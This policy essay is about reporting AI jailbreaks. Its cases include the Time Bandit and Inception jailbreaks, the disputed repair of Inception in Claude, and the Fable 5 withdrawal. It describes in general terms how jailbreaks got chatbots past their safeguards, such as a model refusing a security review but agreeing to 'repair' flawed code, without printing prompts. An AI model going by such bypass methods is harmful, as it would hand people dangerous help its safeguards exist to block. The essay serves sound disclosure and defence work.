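A case starts with a web form, which accepts reports about any company's systems. According to Longpre and colleagues, the form has up to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and the reporter can stay anonymous. It is meant for vulnerabilities, so the lecturer would have to present the jailbreak as a security weakness. Many people in the lecturer's position wouldn't think of contacting a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators than software security experts did.

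If CERT/CC takes the case, its staff try to confirm the flaw and notify the makers of the affected products. CERT/CC normally gives the makers 45 days, then makes the flaw public whether or not they have a fix. It can move the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw.

CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note, a web page that describes the flaw, its likely effects and any solution. For each maker, the note gives the date CERT/CC notified it, whether its product is affected, and any statement it sent.

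The US agency CISA sponsors CERT/CC, but CERT/CC isn't a regulator, so a developer can ignore its messages without breaking any law. The result is a dated public entry with no statement under the company's name, which would make it hard for the company to claim later that nobody had warned it. That probably worries a software maker more than an AI developer, because corporate security teams use these notes to decide what to patch, while hardly anyone checks them before choosing a chatbot.

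### OpenAI and "Time Bandit"

Kuszmar found a jailbreak of ChatGPT and named it Time Bandit. After failing to report it to OpenAI directly, Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC, which notified the company on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later.

CERT/CC's staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. In their tests, ChatGPT removed the request with a notice that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. One version of the jailbreak also worked without logging in, so banning accounts would not have stopped people from using it.

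According to CERT/CC, OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak by the publication date, and an OpenAI spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for disclosing the findings. Kuszmar had not been able to get this response alone. The case doesn't prove that the deadline made OpenAI act, since the company might have acted on any report that reached the right team. But getting a report to that team is a large part of a coordinator's job.

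There is little public information about the repair. CERT/CC doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or report a retest. Below the spokesperson's statement, it also lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from the company. The spokesperson may have replied through another channel, but anyone who checked only the company's entry would conclude that OpenAI had never answered.

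### "Inception" and the other developers

Kuszmar's next case was a jailbreak called Inception, which worked on eight companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. Another researcher, Jacob Liddle, had reported a different jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC combined the two in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which it published on 25 April 2025.

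| Developer | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in its entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | No |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | – | – |

Kuszmar and Liddle didn't have to work through a long list of forms and email addresses. But the companies got very different amounts of time, and CERT/CC doesn't explain why. X had 17 days to deal with a problem that Google had known about for seven weeks. When a jailbreak works on many models, a coordinator that notifies one company late must either keep the other companies' customers uninformed for longer or publish before the last company is ready. Notifying every company on the same day avoids this choice, but the coordinator needs working contacts at every developer before the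 first report arrives.

CERT/CC writes that various developers sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It published only DeepSeek's statement, so outsiders can't tell which of the other companies acted. A table of each company's fixes would have put more pressure on those that had not acted.

DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The report had apparently included text that looked like the model's confidential settings, which DeepSeek said the model had made up. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw, though it promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's page lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, but also names it among the companies affected by both.

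DeepSeek had a point about the settings, because invented text isn't a leak, but that doesn't mean the company was unaffected. The status labels are designed for problems like a faulty component, which a piece of software either contains or doesn't, and they fit poorly when a company accepts that a jailbreak is real but considers it routine.

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but thought they were dangerous because they affected so many services. Each developer could honestly rate Inception, one of the jailbreaks, as ordinary and put it near the bottom of its queue. Only someone who had tested all the models would know that the same method worked on almost all of them.

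### Did the Inception repair last?

The December 2026 complaint about a jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved concerns Inception, and the researcher is evidently Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr links the complaint to Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a July article in IEEE Spectrum about jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models.

According to iGuRu.gr, the research covered seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, Kuszmar tried the Inception jailbreak on Claude again, and the same prompts worked. Kuszmar says the company then did not answer emails about it.

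This is one person's account in a second-hand report, and it doesn't establish how often the prompts worked or on which version of Claude. The most likely innocent explanation is that Anthropic blocked Inception in 2025 and a later model or classifier let it through again. "Resolved" would then have been true when Anthropic wrote it. But the company would have had the original prompts and could have rerun them before each release, which is much easier than looking for new variations.

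CERT/CC last revised its note on the Inception jailbreak on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it. It would be normal for updates to stop that soon for a software flaw, because a patched program usually stays patched, but a jailbreak note needs updating with retest results for each new model. To run those tests, CERT/CC would need accounts that developers agreed not to ban.

By December, CERT/CC had publicly credited Kuszmar twice, and iGuRu.gr describes the July research as joint work with people from CERT/CC's parent institute. If the account is right, Kuszmar still could not get an email answered. A coordinator has the most influence before it publishes its note, while the developer still wants to be able to announce a repair. After publication, a flaw that returns needs a new case with a new date.

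### How long should a developer get?

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy is among the few written with jailbreaks in mind. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may warn them too.

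Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains why the company is shortening its time limits for disclosing flaws in other organisations' software. The old 90-day limit was based on the assumption that people wrote the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. AI models can now help with the fixes, and when one model finds a bug, someone else running a different model is increasingly likely to find it too.

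| Policy | What it covers | Usual time before publication | If the maker doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities that people report to it | 45 days | It publishes anyway |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities it finds in public AI systems, including universal jailbreaks | Up to 60 days | The same limit applies |
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | Flaws it finds in others' software | 90 days | It aims to involve a coordinator after 30 days |
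| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | The same | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | It aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days |

These rules don't entitle the lecturer to anything, since Transluce's policy covers Transluce's own findings and Anthropic's covers flaws in other people's products. The lecturer could still borrow from them by writing in an email, "I will take this to CERT/CC if I have heard nothing in 15 days." That deadline is easier to defend when a leading developer applies the same rule to others.

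Even organisations that support disclosure deadlines sometimes let them slip. Anthropic acknowledges that, contrary to its existing policy, it hasn't published some serious flaws that it reported to developers more than 90 days ago. It is giving those developers another 30 days. Each delay may be justified, because publishing a flaw that thousands of people haven't patched can hurt them more than it hurts the developer. But a developer that expects an extension has less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

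### Deadlines for flaws without a complete fix

Anthropic's argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks. If there is a 10% chance each week that someone else finds the lecturer's method, the chance that someone finds it within 30 days is about 36%, and within 90 days about 74%. At 2% a week, the figures are about 8% and 23%. Nobody knows the real rate, which must vary widely between a trick that anyone might stumble on and a method that took a specialist months.

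For ordinary software, a high rate of rediscovery is a reason to publish a flaw sooner, because people who know about it can install the patch, switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine. The public can't do much about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a toxic gas. Only the developer can change the model, and the possible victims don't know they are at risk. Rediscovery is therefore a reason for the developer to act sooner, but only a weak reason for anyone to publish the method.

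Transluce treats flaws differently depending on whether a fix is available. It applies the 60-day limit to what it calls security vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, attackers could use it to do concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Most other problems with a model's behaviour, including manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors, count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these before it publishes. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep customers from choosing a safer product.

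Universal jailbreaks don't fit this scheme neatly. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but some may have no feasible fix and so fail the third condition. Developers would have a motive to argue that a jailbreak of their model can't be fixed, and since nearly every jailbreak lacks a complete fix, they could use this argument to avoid every deadline. A better test is whether the developer can make the jailbreak noticeably harder to use within 60 days, which is usually possible with a new classifier or closer monitoring.

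Anthropic also allows for slow repairs by working out a timetable with the maker when a fix requires changing critical infrastructure or a technical standard. An AI developer that needs to retrain a model could reasonably ask for the same treatment, provided it commits to interim measures and a date for the fix.

Another objection to fixed deadlines is that publication can do more harm than the flaw. Transluce's exceptions address this by letting it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as ones that would let someone produce dangerous chemical or biological materials, especially where nobody can patch the system. Transluce may also keep back some of its test prompts, even from the developer. A developer that receives 20 working prompts could block only those 20 and claim the flaw is fixed. If Transluce has held back another 20, it can use them to check whether the fix blocks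 the method or only the examples.

A further exception, which is harder to defend, lets Transluce skip the advance warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This exception gives developers a reason to adopt better terms, and a tester who fears a lawsuit may have no safe way to give notice. But if a jailbreak is dangerous, the people at risk would suffer for the developer's bad behaviour. A coordinator can avoid this by notifying the company without revealing who found the flaw.

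Deadlines do suit jailbreaks if they trigger different steps. If the developer has not replied after 15 days, the lecturer could go to a coordinator. After 45 days, the coordinator could publish that a jailbreak exists, which companies it told and when, how serious it considers the harm, and what each company has done. It could keep the method secret for as long as the jailbreak works.

### Sending one report to several companies

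Kuszmar's article begins with a game of Fortnite in which an AI-driven Darth Vader explained how to count cards and make napalm, according to AInauten News' summary of the same title, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026). A player who wanted to report that conversation would have to consider both the game's maker and the model's supplier.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to remove this burden. The reporter first answers a few questions about the kind of problem, and the answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are always required, fewer than half as many as on CERT/CC's form, but a full report can cover more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems the researchers compared. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format.

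A reporter using FLARE-AI can download the report and send it themselves, in which case the tool neither stores nor forwards it, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI accepts reports of harm that has already happened as well as flaws, so the analyst could use it too and address the report only to the developer concerned.

The researchers designed it with people who would receive the reports, including staff from CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This makes reports more likely to arrive in a form the recipients can use, but it doesn't oblige any of them to act. Someone still has to reproduce the jailbreak on each model, agree on a common publication date and write again when a company stops replying. The lecturer's safest plan would be to send the full method to a coordinator and the affected developers, and only a general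 description to any database that publishes the reports it receives.

Developers can also pass reports to each other under the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement. The Forum's members include Microsoft and the best-known model developers, according to Kumari's *Explained*. In the best case, the lecturer writes to one company and several others repair their models within days.

But the lecturer cannot tell whether the first company shared anything. Sharing also depends on that company having taken the report seriously. If its staff filed the jailbreak under "out of scope", they are unlikely to send it to their competitors, who then remain exposed. Sharing within the Forum also doesn't reach developers outside it. CERT/CC had to notify a Chinese company and a French one about Inception, and the next jailbreak may affect other firms that have not been invited to join. The proposed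 clearinghouse would solve these problems by notifying every affected developer itself.

The lecturer can at least ask the first company whether it has told the others. If it says no or doesn't reply, that alone is a good reason to involve a coordinator, even if the company has fixed its own model.

### Publishing as a last resort

Publication gets attention quickly. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, published an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led to Anthropic's public denial, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A developer under public attack has to defend its product while assessing the report, and the defense can take attention away from the assessment.

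A month later, in July 2026, Pliny withheld a technique despite a habit of publishing them, evidently judging this one too dangerous to release. Withholding keeps the method from attackers who couldn't have found it themselves, but it doesn't fix anything unless the developer gets the details. The public also can't check the claim, so readers may dismiss a genuine jailbreak as boasting or believe an exaggerated claim because its author seems responsible.

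A coordinator can solve part of this problem by testing the method privately and confirming publicly that it works. The lecturer then has several options that don't involve publishing the prompts.

| What becomes public | Pressure on the developer | Help for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The dates of the reports and replies | Modest | Almost none |
| A coordinator's confirmation that the jailbreak works | Considerable | They learn that a method exists |
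| A general description of the method | Considerable | A starting point |
| The working prompts | Greatest | Immediate use |

CERT/CC used the third option for both Time Bandit and Inception, describing how the jailbreaks worked without printing complete prompts. That was reasonable for flaws it considered mitigated or of low severity. In the lecturer's toxic gas case, it should go no further than the second option.

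Even a simple record of dates can be informative, and it can count against the person who publishes it. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* appeared after 94 days of "non-response", according to its full title, but the published record includes the text of two replies from Anthropic. The author may have meant that neither reply dealt with the substance, which would be a fair complaint, but "non-response" is the wrong word for it. Readers can judge for themselves because the author released the correspondence.

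Publishing the working prompts makes most sense when they can do little harm, or when so many attackers already have them that secrecy protects only the developer's reputation. Even then, the reporter should warn every affected company first, because a jailbreak that one developer knows about may be unknown to another. A missed deadline alone is not enough reason to publish, because the instructions for the gas are just as dangerous after the developer has ignored the lecturer for 45 days.

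## When should a report go to a government?

A government can order a developer to withdraw a model or hand over records, which no coordinator can do. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, less than two days after the head of Amazon told officials about a jailbreak. The government acted before anyone had agreed how dangerous the jailbreak was.

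### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

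Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

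On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) says the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, and Anthropic made further changes. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and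 Fable became available again the next day.

The main change was the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities Fable had found for Amazon. So either the classifier blocks little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, or the government should have worried about Opus too.

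In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with officials on protocols for future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

### Did Anthropic have a chance to fix the flaw first?

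White House adviser David Sacks blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account isn't first-hand.

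A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials had provided only verbal evidence by that evening, and the order gave no specific details of their concern.

Amazon probably told Anthropic before the order, but the date is uncertain. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic "promptly". Kahn (2026), writing three days before them in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty expert, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and writes that nobody expected an export control to follow. Her account suggests that Anthropic already had the paper when the order arrived.

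Anthropic had no realistic chance to finish the new classifier before the order. Training and testing it took more than two weeks, and Anthropic can't have had Amazon's findings on Fable for more than three days, because the model had been public only that long. Anthropic did have a chance to switch the model off, and it chose to argue instead. A temporary block on some coding requests might have satisfied both sides, but the accounts of that Friday mention only a fix or a withdrawal.

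### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's concern started with Mythos, which can find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Officials thought that bypassing Fable's safeguards would give people access to those abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious.

Officials may have had another reason. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Tom's Hardware describes the report as being about access to Mythos, while *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says officials suspected the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion deserves little weight because no evidence for it has been published.

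Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do the same work. Moussouris supports this argument in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers had given Fable code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

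Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer but isn't paying for the review, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Moussouris's description also sounds milder than Anthropic's later one, in which Fable once wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The two may describe the same thing, since trying the attack again is a good way to test a repair.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that other models could review code in much the same way. Most had not seen Amazon's paper when they signed, so they could vouch for the other models' abilities but not for the details of the finding.

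The evidence from CAISI is second-hand and mixed. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the US official said CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both statements could be true, because a strong set of safeguards can have one weak spot. CAISI's test results would be much better evidence than either summary.

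On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that this finding gave attackers little they didn't already have. The government's initial alarm was still reasonable, because one company had found a gap within three days of the launch, and officials couldn't know on Thursday night what else a determined attacker might find. That was a good reason to start testing immediately, but a weak reason to withdraw the model from everyone.

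Moussouris also predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms suggest that the fix did make the model worse at defence.

### A decision without a scale or a procedure

Officials asked whether someone could get past the safeguards, and the answer was yes. Anthropic instead asked whether doing so gave an attacker anything new, and its tests indicated that it didn't. An agreed severity scale, like the one Anthropic drafted afterwards, would at least have required both sides to argue about the same question.

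The government also had no set procedure for handling the report, so a scale alone wouldn't have solved everything. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but didn't say whether this was before the order. Joint technical work came after it. A better procedure would have required officials to reproduce the jailbreak, compare the results with those from other models and give Anthropic their evidence in writing. If they feared an attack in the meantime, they could have asked for a temporary restriction on the riskiest requests.

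Export law was also poorly suited to the job. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses online. The order cut off allies as well. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable.

The government's choice of target is also hard to justify. If the danger was the technique, officials should have been at least as interested in the other models on which it worked. Mythos's special abilities don't justify the choice either because, as Kahn points out, Amazon's jailbreak didn't unlock the model's ability to link vulnerabilities into an attack.

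Jassy's success also had little to do with how severe the problem was. As a chief executive, he reached the Treasury secretary within a day, while Barton-Cooper's chemical weapons report to xAI got only an automated reply. A government that relies on personal calls will hear about the problems that well-connected people happen to notice.

An outside expert, Moussouris, did not settle the argument either. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". A reviewer's perceived politics don't justify dismissing a technical review, but the risk of such objections is a good reason for both sides to agree on reviewers before a dispute starts.

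### Legal routes open to outsiders

Most people can't telephone the Treasury secretary. The table lists the main formal routes as of December 2026.

| Route | Who may report | What the body can compel | Does the reporter get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: national authority | Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act | Information and corrections to AI systems, but not to general-purpose models | Depends on national procedure |
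| EU AI Act: the Commission's AI Office | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Documents, access for testing, safety measures and withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act sets no deadline for one |
| EU AI Act: scientific panel | Only the panel can issue an alert | Nothing itself, but the Commission can respond with the powers above | No right to one for people who send the panel evidence |
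| California's SB 53: Office of Emergency Services | Anyone, about a "critical safety incident" | No repairs; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers | None promised |
| US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | Participating companies, and others through the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Nothing | None promised |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Documents and testimony; it can also sue | It doesn't resolve individual complaints |
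| Britain's Ofcom | Anyone | Information and changes to services the law covers, backed by fines | It doesn't rule on individual complaints |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | People in Australia who are targets of certain kinds of online abuse | Removal of the material | Yes, it handles individual complaints |

The European Commission has had the strongest powers over AI models since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. But outsiders have trouble reaching it. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models. Under Article 89, only companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office. The bank would qualify if it ran its own customer chatbot on the model the fraudster was using, but the chemistry lecturer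 wouldn't.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. This route could work well for a universal jailbreak, because the panel has the expertise to judge one and no model of its own to defend. A researcher could send evidence to a panel member, though the Act doesn't require anyone to read it.

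A complaint under the Act also has to identify a breach, and a single jailbreak isn't automatically one. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to eliminate every jailbreak. A record of serious reports that a developer ignored for months would make a stronger complaint than one dangerous answer. Employees and contractors can also use an anonymous reporting tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025.

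California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the public report critical safety incidents but defines them narrowly. An incident generally involves deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk also counts as a critical safety incident. Amazon's jailbreak, the lecturer's report, the bank fraud and Jane Doe's warning about her alleged stalker would all fall outside the definition. The emergency office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

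The US clearinghouse is a poor fit for a different reason. The White House (2026) launched it in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle, mainly to handle the flood of flaws that AI models find in other software, not flaws in the models' own safeguards. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June, ten days before the order against Fable. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the clearinghouse coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

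A jailbreak might still qualify for CISA's ordinary disclosure programme. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law whose definition of a security vulnerability includes anything that could help defeat a security control, and a safety classifier is arguably such a control. But the same law refers to vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", so a jailbreak for attacking power stations is more likely to qualify than one for making toxic gas.

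Anyone reporting to CISA should first check which platform it accepts reports through. A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gives 17 November 2026 as the last day for reporting to CISA through the old platform, VINCE. After that, CISA accepts reports only through VINCE-NT, which replaces it. People can still contact CERT/CC through VINCE.

Consumer-protection agencies can act under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a useful complaint would compare what a developer publicly promised with what it did. For example, a company might tell customers it had fixed a jailbreak when it knew the method still worked. A single complaint rarely leads to an investigation, but many similar ones can reveal a pattern.

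Regulators that handle individual cases are more useful to victims. An Australian woman who found a fake nude of herself online could ask the eSafety Commissioner to have it removed, though this wouldn't fix the image generator. In the EU, a user can file a complaint with a national regulator under the rules for online platforms and has a right to information about its status. The bank's analyst needs the police, who can investigate the fraudster and seek a court order for the account records.

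### What developers have to report themselves

Developers must report certain incidents whether or not an outsider complains. SB 53 gives them 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary EU code sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

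Most jailbreak reports won't trigger these duties, because nobody has suffered harm yet. Beyond these duties, Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the person who reported the jailbreak can't enforce the promise.

An outsider can still make these duties harder to avoid by sending the developer a dated description of the harm and asking whether it has notified a regulator. A developer's report about one incident may leave out the jailbreak that enabled it or an outsider's earlier warning.

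### Arguments for and against telling a government early

The best reason to tell a government early is that someone other than the developer may need to act. If a jailbreak helps attackers hack hospitals, officials can warn the hospitals while the developer works on the model. Officials can also compare models from several companies and test dangerous answers in secure laboratories. They also have less reason than the developer to accept a quick fix. If the US official's account is right, Anthropic would have stopped after its first changes if CAISI and the NSA had not been involved.

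The Fable case is also the best argument against notifying a government early. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, according to Anthropic, and they lost it over a narrow jailbreak. Jassy had told Bessent that the concern applied to all the most advanced models, but the order covered only one company. People who report a problem to a government can't control its response, but they can reduce the risk of an overreaction by including results from other models, stating clearly what they don't know, and asking for a test instead of a ban.

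Officials may also have motives of their own. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns had driven the order "or something else". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If so, the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. None of this proves bad faith, but written findings would have made the decision easier to trust.

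Companies that report flaws can also have mixed motives. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from the order, but it also develops its own AI models. Axios doesn't name the other companies that called officials, and some of them may have been competitors. A government should ask companies to declare such interests and should reproduce every finding before it acts. It shouldn't reject a report just because a rival sent it, since rivals have the skill to find real flaws and a strong incentive to look.

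Leaks are a more practical problem. Gold Eagle could attract thieves and spies, as could the clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris points out that CISA's access keys sat in a public online folder for six months. At least five government bodies took part in the technical talks about Fable. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaking a method, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. That is another reason to give the full method only to the office that will test it.

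Harsh action can also make developers more secretive. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects a recall whenever it shares a jailbreak will share fewer of them, and it may write stricter confidentiality agreements for the researchers who find them. A graded response would give companies less to fear, especially if officials reserved withdrawal for cases where smaller measures had failed or couldn't work in time.

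Companies that share security information also have to consider liability. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies considering Gold Eagle to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a bank's lawyers should first confirm that Congress has renewed it.

Someone who finds a jailbreak should normally tell the developer first. They should also tell a government the same day if attackers are already using the method, or if the danger is so severe and immediate that people outside the company need a warning. Otherwise, they can wait until the developer has ignored the report, rejected it without good reason or failed to fix the flaw. A person threatened or a customer robbed through AI misuse can go to the police at once.

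Whether the lecturer should go to a government depends on how dangerous the chemistry is. If the chatbot only repeats a textbook warning about mixing cleaning products, a government can add little. If another expert confirms that the instructions would let an untrained person kill a roomful of people, the lecturer should contact the developer and the police or a national security agency on the same day. The lecturer should first describe the danger to officials, and send the prompts only after a named person has explained how the agency will store and test them.
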